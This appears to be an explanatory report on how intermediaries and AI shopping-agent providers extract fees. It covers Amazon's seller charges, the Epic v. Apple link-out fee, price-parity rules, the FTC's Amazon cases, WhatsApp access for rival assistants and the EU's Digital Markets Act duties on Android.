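The intermediaries that charge the least handle the most trade. US shops typically pay 2% to 3% of a sale when a customer uses a credit card. Amazon's basic commission, or referral fee, is 8% to 15% for most kinds of goods. Sellers usually also pay for storage, delivery and advertising. According to the FTC, the US competition and consumer authority, these charges together force many sellers to pay close to 50% of their revenue.

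| Intermediary | Usual charge | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Credit card companies and banks (US) | 2–3% | Payment |
| Amazon, referral fee only | 8–15% | A listing and the sale |
| Amazon, all fees | Close to 50% for many sellers, as alleged | The sale, advertising, storage and delivery |
| Apple's App Store | 30%, or 15% for small developers | Distribution and payment for digital goods |

Laws can limit these fees. The European Union caps the largest part of the card fee, which goes to the cardholder's bank, at 0.2% for consumer debit cards and 0.3% for credit cards.

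Publishers Weekly (2023) reported an FTC allegation that Amazon's average share of sales by sellers who used its warehouses rose from 27.6% in 2014 to an estimated 39.5% in 2018. The FTC's *Complaint* (2023) puts the share at nearly half by 2022, for "essentially the same services". It attributes much of the rise to advertising. Sellers could once get a prominent place in the search results for the ordinary commission, but advertised products are now 46 times more likely to attract a click than others. Average fulfilment fees, which cover storage and delivery, also rose by about 30% between 2020 and 2022.

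Amazon replies that sellers can choose whether to buy its advertising or delivery. It says its fulfilment fees average 30% less than the standard shipping offered by other large logistics companies, and 70% less than comparable two-day services. If so, part of the near-50% share pays for cheap delivery, and working out how much of the rest is rent would require comparing it with Amazon's costs.

Recent changes to Amazon's published fees have been small. Amazon did not change its US referral and fulfilment fees in 2025, and it raised fulfilment fees by an average of 8 cents a unit in 2026. In April it added a 3.5% fuel and logistics surcharge. Amazon estimated the surcharge at 17 cents a unit, which implies an average fulfilment fee of just under $5. It cut fees in its European stores by an average of €0.17 a unit.

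Late payouts can cost sellers money that the fee schedule doesn't show. Knox (2026), in *Amazon's Monopoly Problem Is Growing*, reports that Amazon now holds sellers' earnings for days or weeks longer than before. For a seller who borrows at 10% a year, waiting two more weeks for $10,000 costs about $38, or 0.4% of the sale. Knox, whose organisation campaigns on the issue, also puts Amazon's total share at around half.

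In the third quarter of 2026, Amazon received $46.5 billion from services to outside sellers, 9.4% more than a year earlier, and $19.6 billion from advertising, up 10.9%, according to Digital Commerce 360. Sales by its own online stores grew by only 2%. These figures are not enough to calculate a take rate, because they don't include the value of what outside sellers sold and, according to Amazon's accounts, the advertising figure also covers video advertising and spending by publishers and authors.

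### Epic v. Apple: a fee on leaving

Epic Games, the maker of *Fortnite*, sued Apple in 2020 over the App Store's 30% commission and the rules that protected it. One rule stopped developers from telling users inside an app that they could pay less elsewhere. In 2021 Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers rejected Epic's claims under federal competition law but found that this rule broke California's unfair competition law. She ordered Apple to allow buttons and links to other ways of paying, but did not order it to lower its commission.

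Apple allowed the links in January 2024, and charged for using them. According to Indie Tooling's *Apple's link-out fee is at the Supreme Court. Run your numbers* (2026), it took 27% of whatever a user bought within seven days of following a link, or 12% from small developers. Suppose a developer sells an item for $10 and pays 3% to process a payment on its own website:

| How the user pays | Apple takes | Payment costs | Developer keeps |
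|---|---|---|---|
| In the app, 30% commission | $3.00 | – | $7.00 |
| Through a link, 27% commission | $2.70 | $0.30 | $7.00 |
| Through a link, 15% commission | $1.50 | $0.30 | $8.20 |
| Through a link, no commission | $0 | $0.30 | $9.70 |

At 27%, the developer gains nothing by sending users elsewhere and can't offer them a lower price for going.

On April 30, 2025, Judge Gonzalez Rogers found Apple in wilful contempt of her order and barred any commission on linked purchases. In December 2025 the Ninth Circuit upheld the contempt finding but thought a permanent ban on fees went too far. It said Apple could recover costs that are "genuinely and reasonably necessary" to support the links, once the lower court approves a rate. A brief Supreme Court pause in the case ended in August 2026 (Law360's *Supreme Court's Apple App Store Pause Lifted After 24 Hours*). That day, Apple proposed a 15%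 commission, with lower rates of 10% on subscription renewals and 5% for small developers. Epic argues that Apple's own figures support a rate of zero. The judge has not yet set a rate, so Apple collects nothing on these purchases.

The Supreme Court agreed in June 2026 to hear Apple's appeal (Constantin (2026), *Supreme Court will hear Apple's appeal over App Store contempt finding*). It will decide whether a judge can hold a company in contempt for defying the spirit of an order that never mentioned commissions, not whether Apple's 27% commission is fair. In November, 32 states and the District of Columbia backed Epic, as did Spotify and Microsoft (Levytam (2026), *32 States and D.C. Back Epic in Apple's Supreme Court Appeal*). The court will hear the case on January 11, 2027, and will probably rule by the middle of the year. If Apple wins, it could return to its 12% and 27% rates, according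 to one of the press reports collected by Tsai (2026) in *Apple Asks Supreme Court to Review Epic Ruling*.

The same tactic would work against shopping agents. A marketplace that had to admit them could charge an entry fee that cancelled whatever the agent saved its user. A court could limit the fee to the marketplace's costs, but it would have to measure them. In Apple's case, the two sides are still arguing over which documents Apple must hand over.

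### How a price-parity rule hides a fee increase

A price-parity rule, which forbids sellers to charge less elsewhere, removes the usual penalty for raising a fee, which is that customers leave.

Suppose a shop needs to receive an average of $85.50 for each pair of shoes after fees. Without a parity rule, it can charge different prices on a marketplace and on its own website, where selling costs it nothing extra. The rule requires it to charge the same price in both places, and half of its 100 buyers then use the marketplace and half use the website.

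| Marketplace's fee | Parity rule | Price on marketplace | Price on shop's website | Saved by leaving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | No | $95.00 | $85.50 | $9.50 |
| 20% | No | $106.88 | $85.50 | $21.38 |
| 10% | Yes | $90.00 | $90.00 | $0 |
| 20% | Yes | $95.00 | $95.00 | $0 |

Without the rule, doubling the fee more than doubles what a buyer saves by leaving. A marketplace that started with 50 buyers would collect more in fees only if at least 23 stayed. With the rule, buyers have no reason to leave, and the marketplace's income rises from $450 to $950. All 100 buyers pay $5 more, including the 50 who never use the marketplace.

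The rule also discourages rivals from charging lower fees. A new marketplace with a 5% fee could normally attract buyers because the shop could list the shoes there for $90, compared with $106.88 on the old one. If the shop has to charge the same price on both, the lower fee reduces the new marketplace's income without attracting buyers.

Under a parity rule, an agent finds the same price on every site, so checking more of them doesn't help. It might get around the rule by asking the shop for a private quote. A marketplace can scan public web pages for lower prices, but it would struggle to detect an offer made to a single user's agent. An agent provider that became a gatekeeper could also impose its own parity rule.

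Platforms say these rules protect them from free-riding. A narrow rule, which covers only the shop's own website, would deal with that problem while letting the shop charge less on a rival marketplace. A wide rule also covers other marketplaces, so it protects the platform's fee from competition.

### FTC v. Amazon: discounts elsewhere

The FTC and a group of states sued Amazon in September 2023, alleging that it illegally maintains two monopolies, one in large online stores and one in services for marketplace sellers. Their case depends heavily on price parity. Until March 2019, Amazon's contract barred US sellers from offering lower prices on other online channels. Amazon had dropped the clause in Europe in 2013, after several competition authorities opened investigations.

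The FTC alleges that Amazon then enforced the same policy with software. According to an internal document quoted in the complaint, written weeks after the clause disappeared, Amazon's "expectations and policies" had not changed. Amazon constantly scans other shops' prices. If it finds a seller's product for less elsewhere, it can remove the seller's offer from the Buy Box, the part of a product page where customers click to buy. The FTC says many sellers could not survive without the Buy Box, so they raise their prices on other sites to match their Amazon price, which covers Amazon's fees. Amazon says its pricing rules are about customer trust.

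These are allegations, although the contract clause is on record. Fortune reported in October 2024 that Judge John Chun had let the case go forward, which means the alleged conduct could be illegal if the FTC proves it. The trial is scheduled to start on March 29, 2027 (MLex's *US FTC-Amazon antitrust trial pushed back to March 2027*), but in October 2026 the two sides were still arguing over whether to keep that date (Law360's *Scheduling 'Cascade' Hangs Over Amazon's FTC, Calif. Trials*).

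*Price Fixing* (Rhodes, 2026), a short item on a minor news site, reports that the FTC and the states blame Amazon's pricing rules for more than $11 billion a year in higher prices. That estimate, which no court has tested, would come to about $85 a year for each of roughly 130 million American households.

California sued Amazon over similar conduct in 2022. In April 2026 a court ruled against a key part of Amazon's defence (California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Delivers Prime Victory Against Amazon* (2026)). In August a judge refused to order Amazon to stop, because the state had not shown that the conduct was continuing (Law360's *Amazon Beats Calif. AG's 'Ill-Conceived' Injunction Bid*). Amazon has asked the court to reject the state's claims without a trial, arguing that Walmart, Target and Costco set their own prices, so Amazon is not to blame if those prices are high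 (MLex's *Amazon moves for judgment against California's competition claims* (2026)).

Shoppers have also sued Amazon, claiming they overpaid for goods on Walmart's and eBay's marketplaces. Law360's *Consumers Win Partial Class Cert. In Amazon Antitrust Suit* reports that a federal judge in Seattle has let some of them sue as a group. The ruling does not decide whether they overpaid.

### What agent providers have tried to charge

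OpenAI first tried charging a commission. In September 2025 it opened a checkout inside ChatGPT that was free for users but charged merchants a fee on each completed sale, reportedly 4% for those using Shopify. At that rate, OpenAI would earn $4 on a $100 purchase but only $1.20 on a $30 purchase, which would only just cover the rough French estimate of what a complex agent task costs. In March 2026 OpenAI backed away from this approach, leaving merchants to use their own checkouts while it focused on helping people find products.

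This failure is weak evidence about what agents could charge later. Few people bought anything through ChatGPT, so a merchant lost little by staying out. The $18 ceiling in the earlier shoe shop example applied to an agent whose users the shop mostly could not reach any other way.

Google has concentrated on signing up merchants. In September 2026 it automatically enrolled Shopify merchants in its checkout, whereas OpenAI had made merchants apply. Automatic enrolment quickly gives Google a large selection of goods. It may also make it easier to introduce a fee later, since merchants would by then lose orders if they left.

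Advertising is the other way to charge sellers. OpenAI shows labelled advertisements below ChatGPT's answers and keeps them out of its more expensive subscriptions. Advertisements have no stated take rate, but their cost per sale implies one. Suppose a shoe shop pays $60 to show an advertisement 1,000 times, and this leads to three sales of $100 each. The advertising costs $20 per sale, or 20% of the price, which is five times OpenAI's reported commission. Amazon's history suggests that a low commission is a poor guide to what sellers will pay in total if the provider can later sell places in the ranking too.

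With a subscription, the user pays instead. A $20 monthly fee comes to $240 a year, or 2% of spending for someone who spends $12,000 a year through the agent. Subscriptions remove the provider's reason to favour more expensive goods, but people who shop little would pay a high percentage, and most users have so far preferred free versions.

### When the agent knows what its user would pay

Personalised pricing means charging each buyer according to what they are willing to pay. Shops usually have to guess this amount, but an agent with data on hundreds of offers its user has accepted or rejected may be able to estimate it fairly accurately.

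Suppose a shop is the only seller of a jacket that costs it $70. Three buyers would pay at most $80, $90 and $100. If the shop has to charge everyone the same price, it makes the most profit at $90, and two of them buy.

| | Prices | Shop's gain | Buyers' gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| One price | $90 | $40 | $10 |
| Personal prices | $80, $90 and $100 | $60 | $0 |

With personal prices, the third buyer also gets a jacket, so the total gain rises from $50 to $60, but the shop takes all $60. The shop would pay up to $20 for the information. An agent provider could sell this information openly or charge a higher commission to shops that receive it.

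But if two competing shops sold the jacket and both knew what each buyer would pay, they would undercut each other until the price was close to $70, and the information would be worth nothing to either. A provider that wanted to profit from the information would therefore give it to one shop and leave the other out of its recommendations. An agent that served its user would keep the user's limit secret and ask both shops for a price.

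Some sellers already show different people different prices. In December 2025, 437 volunteers bought the same groceries through the delivery company Instacart for a study by Consumer Reports and Groundwork Collaborative. At one Washington supermarket, a dozen eggs cost $3.99, $4.28, $4.59 or $4.79 depending on the shopper (Manchon, 2026, *AI agents are deciding who captures the value*). The highest price was 20% above the lowest. Instacart said the tests were random and used no personal data. It ended them within two weeks of the report. Such tests are not personalised pricing, but companies use them to learn how much a higher price reduces sales.

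Finding these price differences took 437 volunteers because each shopper sees only one price. An agent provider with millions of users would see all the prices, and could warn its users or ask for the lowest price on their behalf. But if Instacart were paying it a commission, the provider could also choose not to tell them.

An intermediary that sets both what the buyer pays and what the seller receives can raise its take rate without announcing a fee. Manchon cites an Oxford study of more than 1.5 million trips by 258 Uber drivers in Britain. After Uber introduced a new pricing algorithm in 2023, its share of fares rose from around 25% to 29%, and on some trips it exceeded half. Drivers' hourly earnings, adjusted for inflation and before costs, fell from over £22 to just over £19, while passengers paid more per trip. Uber said it did not recognise the figures. An agent that quoted its user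 one price and paid the shop another could raise its share in the same way, without the user or the shop seeing the difference.

### When an intermediary decides which bids a seller sees

Agents could also bid for things such as a used car, a hotel's last room or an advertising slot. Whoever runs the auction or relays the bids can profit from what the bidders and the seller cannot see.

In August 2026 the FTC and 22 attorneys general accused Amazon of exploiting this in its advertising auctions. Amazon sells places in its search results through what is supposed to be a second-price auction, in which the highest bidder wins but pays only enough to beat the next bid. If two sellers bid $2.00 and $1.20 a click, the winner should pay about $1.20. The Alaska Department of Law, quoting a senior Amazon executive, says Amazon instead used a "proxy 2nd price that we calculate". If the proxy were $1.70,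 the winner would pay an extra 50 cents a click without knowing it.

Amazon's alleged ad surcharges affected more than a million brands and sellers over more than seven years, according to the Maryland Attorney General's *Maryland, FTC Sue Amazon Over Secret Ad Surcharge Scheme* (2026). In November the plaintiffs added that Amazon had secretly raised some advertising prices by as much as 250%, which increased its revenue by $87 million (Law360's *FTC Claims Amazon Inflated Ad Auction Prices By 250%*). That is less than 0.5% of Amazon's current quarterly advertising revenue, so the wider claim depends on how often Amazon made such increases.

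Amazon denies that advertisers lost anything. It says the average cost per click on its main search ads stayed flat after inflation from 2019 to 2024, while the share of clicks that led to a sale rose. It also says advertisers base their bids on results, so they would bid less if clicks became too expensive. But a flat price doesn't rule out a surcharge, because the price might have fallen without one.

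An intermediary can take more if it also decides which bids arrive. Liu, Rubinstein and colleagues (2026), in *Single-Item Auctions with a Monopolist Intermediary*, modelled this with AI agents' trade in mind. Suppose someone auctions a lamp with a minimum price of $40, and two buyers value it at $90 and $70. Normally the first buyer wins and pays $70. If a single company carries all the bids, it can do better for itself in three steps:

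1. It sells the right to be the only bidder. The sole bidder will get the lamp for $40, so this right is worth $50 to the first buyer and $30 to the second.
2. The first buyer wins the right for $30, the most the second would pay.
3. The company forwards only the first buyer's bid, and the seller receives $40.

The buyer still pays $70, but $30 of it now goes to the company instead of the seller. The seller's auction has in effect become a sale at a fixed price of $40. Liu and colleagues prove that the same happens to any auction the seller could design, as long as one bidder can control every bid the seller receives.

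The seller can respond by raising the minimum price, but the intermediary then adds its own charge on top. In the simplest case, the item costs the seller nothing, and there is one buyer, who is equally likely to value it at any amount from $0 to $100.

| | Buyer pays in total | Chance of a sale | Seller's average income | Intermediary's average income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intermediary | $50 | 50% | $25 | – |
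| Seller sets its price first | $75 | 25% | $12.50 | $6.25 |
| Intermediary sets its charge first | $75 | 25% | $6.25 | $12.50 |

Moving first is an advantage here, so an agent provider that published a fixed commission before sellers set their prices would be in the better position. However, Liu and colleagues show that this does not always hold. If a few possible buyers would pay vastly more than the rest, a seller that sets its price first can still earn almost none of what it would earn without the intermediary. If both sides choose at the same time, each can end up much worse off than if either had moved first.

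The model assumes that every buyer has to go through one company. If the $90 buyer could also bid directly, the company could not sell anyone the right to be the only bidder.

### What 2%, 10% and 20% would mean for the whole economy

Americans' consumer spending came to just under $20 trillion in 2024, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis, which compiles the US national accounts. Rounding this to $20 trillion gives a rough idea of what agents' fees could add up to. The table makes three assumptions:

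- Agents handle either a tenth of this spending ($2 trillion) or 60% of it ($12 trillion).
- The provider takes the same percentage of every purchase.
- The service costs 1.5% of each purchase, including a normal return for the provider's owners. This is the $1.50 that the provider needed in the $100 shoe example.

| Take rate | Fees on a tenth of spending | Of which rent | Fees on 60% of spending | Of which rent |
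|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | $40 billion | $10 billion | $240 billion | $60 billion |
| 10% | $200 billion | $170 billion | $1.2 trillion | $1.02 trillion |
| 20% | $400 billion | $370 billion | $2.4 trillion | $2.22 trillion |

Most of a 2% fee pays for the service, while nearly all of a 20% fee is rent. The rent in a 2% fee depends heavily on the assumed cost of the service. It would double if the service cost 1% and disappear if it cost 2%. A 10% fee on a tenth of spending would cost about $1,500 a year per household if sellers passed it on in full.

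Even the smaller scenario is a long way off. A tenth of consumer spending is more than Americans spent at online retailers in 2024, which the Census Bureau put at about $1.2 trillion. The larger scenario, $12 trillion, would have to include spending that people don't usually call shopping. Official consumer spending includes more than $5 trillion for the rent that homeowners are treated as paying themselves and for health care that insurers and the government pay for. $12 trillion would be about four-fifths of the rest.

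A flat 20% fee is also unrealistic for most purchases. Supermarkets that earn a few cents on each dollar of sales would have to raise their prices, and shoppers would then have good reason to shop there without an agent. On a $30,000 car, the fee would be $6,000 for a task that might cost a few dollars in computing, so the buyer and dealer would gain a lot by dealing directly. Fees of 20% to 30% have lasted mainly where the goods are digital and cost almost nothing to copy, or where the fee also covers services such as delivery. Card companies are the closest precedent for an intermediary in most purchases, and they take 2% to 3% in the United States. To average well above that across the economy, agent providers would probably have to charge different rates for different goods or stop sellers from offering lower prices elsewhere.

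Some of these fees would replace costs that sellers already pay. If agents that took 10% replaced advertising that had cost sellers 10%, sellers would pay the same amount to a different company. Agent providers might not keep all the rent, because competition for users could make them spend much of it on cash back and default positions, but sellers would still pay the same fees.

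## Whether interoperability rules and open protocols would lower rents

A marketplace that can refuse agents can charge them for entry, and an agent provider that can refuse sellers can charge them too. Interoperability, the ability of services from different companies to work together, can refer to two remedies. An open protocol gives agents and shops a shared technical language, while an access duty requires a company to admit rivals on fair terms. A marketplace that adopts an open protocol can still refuse an agent's requests if it has no access duty. If it has the duty but no protocol, it must let the agent in, but the agent may have to click through pages built for people.

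### What the protocols do in one purchase

Suppose an agent is buying the running shoes from the earlier example, for no more than $100 and with delivery by Friday. Five protocols could each handle part of the job:

| Protocol | Its part in the purchase | Who developed it | What companies still decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model Context Protocol (MCP) | Connects the agent to outside tools, such as a shop's stock list or the user's calendar | Anthropic | Which agents may use a tool |
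| Agent2Agent (A2A) | Lets the user's agent ask the shop's agent whether the shoes can arrive by Friday | Google | Whether to answer another company's agent |
| Agentic Commerce Protocol | Passes the catalogue, basket, total and order between ChatGPT and the shop | OpenAI and Stripe | Which shops OpenAI lists, and in what order |
| Universal Commerce Protocol | Does the same for Google's services and other agents | Google, with retailers | Which shops Google lists, and in what order |
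| Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) | Attaches a signed record that the user authorised the purchase | Google, with payment companies | Which agents a bank or card network trusts |

Anthropic gave up sole control of MCP in December 2025, when it contributed the protocol to the Agentic AI Foundation, a new body under the nonprofit Linux Foundation (2025). The new body's top tier of members includes Amazon's cloud business, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. It told The Stack, a technology news site, that "no single member can steer things unilaterally". Google had given A2A to the Linux Foundation earlier that year. Companies that stand to profit from the two commerce protocols were more directly involved in developing them. Rinehart reports that Google, for example, developed its own with Shopify, Etsy, Wayfair, Target and Walmart.

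The Autorité de la concurrence worries that a dominant company could use standards for agentic commerce to impose its own rules on everyone else. Its sixth recommendation, which is not binding, is that companies develop and maintain these standards through transparent, open and collaborative processes. It wants the standards to be as open as security and reliability allow, preferably with open-source software.

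Neutral management of a protocol would prevent some abuses, such as a standard that works best with its author's own agent. But it would not affect how agents rank shops or which shops providers admit. A protocol specifies how a shop states its price and delivery date, and the agent provider still decides which shop to recommend. OpenAI decides which shops may join its programme and may later remove products or ban sellers that break its policies, according to the law firm FBT Gibbons. Visa and Mastercard are building similar checks into their payment networks, so a shop could accept an agent's order and still lose the sale because the card network did not recognise the agent.

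A shared protocol makes connections cheaper, but a powerful agent provider can benefit more than the shops do. In the earlier shoe shop example, the shop would pay an agent up to $18 a sale if connecting were free, and up to $12 if it cost $6 a sale. If a protocol cut that cost to 60 cents, the highest fee would rise to $17.40, so the provider could take the whole saving. The protocol lowers fees only if it also brings in rival agents that the same buyers use. When half of the shop's dependent customers consulted a second agent, the first could charge no more than $10.50.

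### Meta's ban on rival assistants in WhatsApp

The clearest test of an access duty so far concerns WhatsApp. Businesses can connect their systems to WhatsApp through the WhatsApp for Business API, for example to answer customers' questions. AI companies also used the API to let people message assistants such as ChatGPT. On October 15, 2025, Meta changed its terms to ban general-purpose AI assistants from the API, though businesses could still use AI for customer service.

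Once the ban took effect in January 2026, OpenAI, Perplexity and Microsoft were among the companies that closed their WhatsApp assistants, according to Digital Watch's *Italy becomes test case for WhatsApp AI chatbot monetisation*. Meta kept its own assistant, which it had built into WhatsApp's search bar and which users could not remove. Meta argued that the interface was for businesses and their customers to communicate, and that supporting general-purpose chatbots would require substantial resources.

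Italy's competition authority was the first to intervene, ordering Meta to suspend the ban. Meta then readmitted rivals in Italy from February 16, charging about €0.057 per reply. In March it extended the offer to the rest of the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway), at €0.0490 to €0.1323 per message depending on the country, Dataconomy reported.

These fees are small per message, but they add up. If someone asked an assistant ten questions a day and got one message in reply to each, the assistant's provider would pay between €14.70 and €39.69 a month in fees, and most people use assistants for free. For a shopping agent, if a conversation took 15 replies and one in ten conversations led to a sale, the fees would come to between €7 and €20 per sale, more than the $4 the agent provider earned in the $100 shoe example.

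Charging Meta's own assistant the same fee would not have solved the problem, because Meta would have been paying itself while its rivals bore a real expense. An equal fee can still exclude competitors, so a rule against discrimination may achieve little unless it also limits the fee.

According to the European Commission's *Commission imposes interim measures on Meta to preserve free access to WhatsApp* (2026), the Commission opened an antitrust investigation in December 2025. On June 9, 2026, it concluded that Meta appeared to hold a dominant position in messaging and that the fee was in practice equivalent to the ban. It gave Meta five working days to restore the terms that applied before October 15, 2025, including free access. A competition authority imposes interim measures like these before finishing its case when it fears damage that it could not later repair. If Meta disobeys, the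 Commission can fine it up to 10% of its annual turnover.

Meta called the order overreach, "subsidized by the many European companies that pay" for the same product (Chan (2026), in *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots*). That complaint became stronger on October 1, when Meta resumed charging businesses in general for replies to customers, so a European shop may now pay for a kind of message that OpenAI can send for free. A fee based on Meta's cost per message would address the complaint, but the Commission would have to work out that cost.

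Meta appealed to the EU's General Court in August, according to its lawyers at Slaughter and May. It has some reason for hope, because EU judges suspended an earlier interim order against the data company IMS Health (Steptoe's *Must Meta open WhatsApp to competing AI assistants*). In the full text of the Meta decision, published in October, the Commission rejected Meta's arguments that rivals did not need WhatsApp, that technical pressures justified the ban, and that the fees had restored real access (MLex's *Meta’s interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission*). The order can last until June 2029, but Teresa Ribera, the commissioner in charge, hopes to decide the case before then.

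Under Meta's *New pricing policy for AI Providers leveraging the WhatsApp Business Platform* (2026), Meta admits rival assistants only in countries where the law requires it to. It stopped charging them in the 30 countries of the European Economic Area on May 13, a few weeks before the Commission's order. It has also admitted them free of charge in Türkiye since October 15, but still charges them in Brazil. Meta still bans them elsewhere, so the order has not persuaded it that openness is good for its business.

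The case is a limited precedent for marketplaces because the Commission relied partly on the fact that Meta had developed the interface for outside companies and had previously let AI assistants use it. Amazon has never opened its customers' accounts to outside shopping agents. A competition authority would need a different argument to make Amazon give Muse access, and would first have to show that Amazon was dominant.

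### Which duties in the Digital Markets Act reach agents

An antitrust investigation has no deadline, and a market may change before it ends. The EU's Digital Markets Act (DMA) instead sets duties in advance for "gatekeepers", large companies that the Commission has designated for particular services. There are seven such companies and 23 such services, including Amazon's marketplace, Google Search, Android, Apple's iOS and WhatsApp. Several of the duties matter for shopping agents:

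- **Phone features.** Apple and Google must give outside developers the same access to features of their operating systems as their own services have.
- **Ranking.** A gatekeeper may not rank its own products above similar ones from other companies.
- **Prices elsewhere.** A designated marketplace may not stop sellers from charging less on other sites, so price-parity rules are illegal there.
- **Personal data.** Users can let another company collect data such as their Amazon purchase history.
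- **Search data.** Google must share data on searches with competitors. In July 2026 the Commission decided that chatbots with search functions qualify, and it set a formula for the price (European Commission's *Commission provides guidance to Google for AI interoperability on Android* (2026)). Sharing starts in January 2027.

Together, these duties let a European agent learn what its user has bought on Amazon and find the same product at a lower price elsewhere. They do not clearly give the agent a right to log in to Amazon and place an order. The duty to open features applies to operating systems and virtual assistants, not to marketplaces.

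The DMA also has a gap in its coverage of agent providers. If Google builds an agent into its search engine, the duties for search apply to the agent, but ChatGPT is not part of any designated service, however many people shop with it. *Is the DMA Ready for Agentic AI* considers whether agents could count as online intermediaries, search engines, operating systems, browsers or virtual assistants. ICLE thinks a provider cannot become a gatekeeper through its AI services alone unless they fit one of the existing categories. "Virtual assistant" seems the most natural fit, but the Commission has not yet designated anyone under it.

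In its first review of the DMA, published in April 2026, the Commission decided that the law needed no amendment. It will assess whether to designate some AI services as virtual assistants and consider whether to update the duties that apply to AI. It can make some of those updates without new legislation (European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament, the Council* (2026)). Designation would bar a provider such as OpenAI from favouring its own products in its recommendations, but would not cap the commission it could charge sellers.

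In October 2025 Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) gave Google "strategic market status" in general search, and gave Apple and Google the same status in mobile platforms. The status lasts five years and lets the CMA impose rules on how the companies treat rivals, but the CMA must justify each rule separately. The search decision covers the AI answers in Google's results but, at least initially, not the Gemini assistant.

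The French authority would start with persuasion. In its fifth recommendation, it urges companies to set technical and contractual terms that let outside agents work with the services of large integrated companies, and to make moving data between agents practical. It wants governments to enforce existing law fully and try non-binding guidance before writing new rules. Meta's behaviour in countries that did not compel it to open its service suggests that persuasion alone will not open a service whose owner has a competing agent.

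### What Google has to open on Android

About 60% of mobile users in the EU have Android phones. Many of the functions that make an assistant useful there, such as waking it by voice or letting it act inside other apps, were almost exclusively available to Google's Gemini. On July 16, 2026, the Commission ordered Google to open 11 features to rivals free of charge. The European Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings* groups them by what they let an assistant do:

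1. **Start.** The user can call any assistant by holding down the home button or saying its wake word.
2. **Understand.** With the user's consent, the assistant can see what is on the screen and search data that apps have stored on the phone.
3. **Act.** It can send a message, change a setting or operate another app in the background, for example to order a shopping list from a supermarket.
4. **Run.** It can use the phone's own AI models and keep working while the user does something else.

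Google has until August 1, 2027, to do most of this, and another year to let several assistants listen for their own wake words at once. It must give rivals any new functions of these features at the same time as its own services. It may not make rivals' users take extra steps or reserve a feature for the default assistant.

The order matters for shopping because an agent that can operate apps does not need a separate agreement with every shop. It could open the supermarket's app on the user's phone, much as Comet opened Amazon's website in the user's browser. But the order binds Google and not the supermarket, which could still try to detect the agent or forbid it in its terms.

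Google may restrict five of the features to assistants that meet conditions on privacy, security and integrity. The five include operating other apps and reading stored data, which Wolters Kluwer's *Keeping the Gate* (2026), a commentary published on a competition law blog, considers the most valuable features to a rival. Google sets up the certification scheme, approves any outside certifiers and appoints the body that hears appeals. Google can also suspend an assistant when it has evidence of serious and immediate harm to users. In an earlier decision on Apple, the Commission insisted that a gatekeeper could not choose which companies benefit from interoperability.

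Google's discretion has some limits. It may not impose commercial conditions, must publish draft terms by February 2027 for comment by rivals and the Commission, and must answer each application within four weeks. But a regulator will find it hard to check conditions such as being "adequately hardened against key agentic risks". The final order also replaced some of the draft's precise technical requirements with general descriptions of results, and made most of Google's progress reports public only on request. Rivals will therefore have less information to show that Google gives them worse access.

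### What earlier mandates achieved

The simplest precedent is phone number portability. From November 2003, US mobile carriers had to let customers keep their numbers when they changed carrier. Minjung Park (2011), in *The Economic Impact of Wireless Number Portability*, found that average prices then fell by about 1% on plans with the fewest minutes, 5% on medium plans and 7% on the largest. These reductions were modest and went mainly to heavy users. Agents' access to shops would also be harder to maintain than number portability, because a phone number works the same way with every carrier, while an agent's access has to keep working each time a shop changes its website.

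Open banking is a closer comparison, since it lets outside software act on a customer's account. The CMA found in 2016 that only 3% of British personal customers changed bank in a year. It ordered the nine largest banks to let customers share their account data with other companies and make payments through them. The service began in January 2018 and had more than 10 million users by early 2025, though that number doesn't show whether banking became cheaper. The banks also had to fund a separate body to write the technical standard, which kept any one of them from controlling it and is a useful model for agents.

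App stores show how much a platform can do to weaken a mandate. The DMA has obliged Apple to allow other app stores on iPhones in the EU since March 2024. Apple responded with new terms that included a fee of €0.50 the first time each user installed a rival store in a given year. Epic Games hoped for 100 million installations of its mobile store by the end of 2024, across iPhones in the EU and Android phones worldwide, but got 29 million. Another store, Setapp Mobile, closed in early 2026.

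Epic blamed Apple's warnings and extra steps for some of the shortfall. By its count, about 65% of people who tried to install its store on an iPhone gave up. After Apple shortened the process in 2025, that fell to about 25%, though neither the law nor Epic's store had changed. The figures come from Apple's opponent in court, but they suggest that small obstacles can undo much of the effect of a legal right.

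The Commission gives a more favourable account in its review. It reports that alternative app stores have emerged and are expanding, that more than 40 companies have built the new data-transfer tools into their services, and that new messaging services can now exchange messages with WhatsApp. These results show that new companies can enter, which has to happen before competition can reduce rents. But the Commission does not say how many people use the stores or whether developers' fees fell, so the results do not show whether rents fell.

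### How a platform can admit agents and still hold them back

A company that must admit rivals can still choose how they gain access. FBT Gibbons describes this as saying yes, "but only this way", and thinks it may matter more than outright refusal. Shopify, for example, asks developers of agents that buy for people to include a human review step, and directs them to use its own checkout technology. This may prevent mistaken orders, but it also keeps Shopify in the payment process, where it earns fees.

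A marketplace could use the same method to protect its rent. It could give agents an official interface that shows ordinary prices but not members' discounts, and that lets them place repeat orders but not cancel them. The marketplace could then truthfully claim to admit every agent, but the agents could not find all of its best offers or move a repeat order to a cheaper shop. To be useful, an access duty would have to cover whatever the customer can do by hand, as the Android order does by requiring access as effective as Google's own.

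Security rules can serve the same purpose, because a regulator often can't tell a necessary precaution from an excuse. The regulator can check whether the platform's own agent has to pass the same security test as rival agents, and who runs that test. Under certified delegation, somebody other than the platform should run it. Google's role in certifying its competitors partly fails that condition, even if Google behaves well.

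### The case against access duties

Opponents of mandates point out that if criminals took control of an assistant that can operate every app on a phone, they could empty a bank account or read private messages. Rinehart thinks such a mandate is premature and says it would override private contracts and make companies rebuild their systems. He would rather leave room for experiments than endorse one protocol. Capable agents may be able to translate between protocols, so competing standards would not necessarily split the market.

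Access duties may also delay products. Apple blames the DMA for holding back the AI version of its assistant Siri in the EU, but the Commission rejects that explanation, according to Agence Europe's *Meta has five days to restore free access to its WhatsApp platform*. Apple has an interest in making the law look burdensome, but a company that must share a feature from the first day may prefer to launch it elsewhere first.

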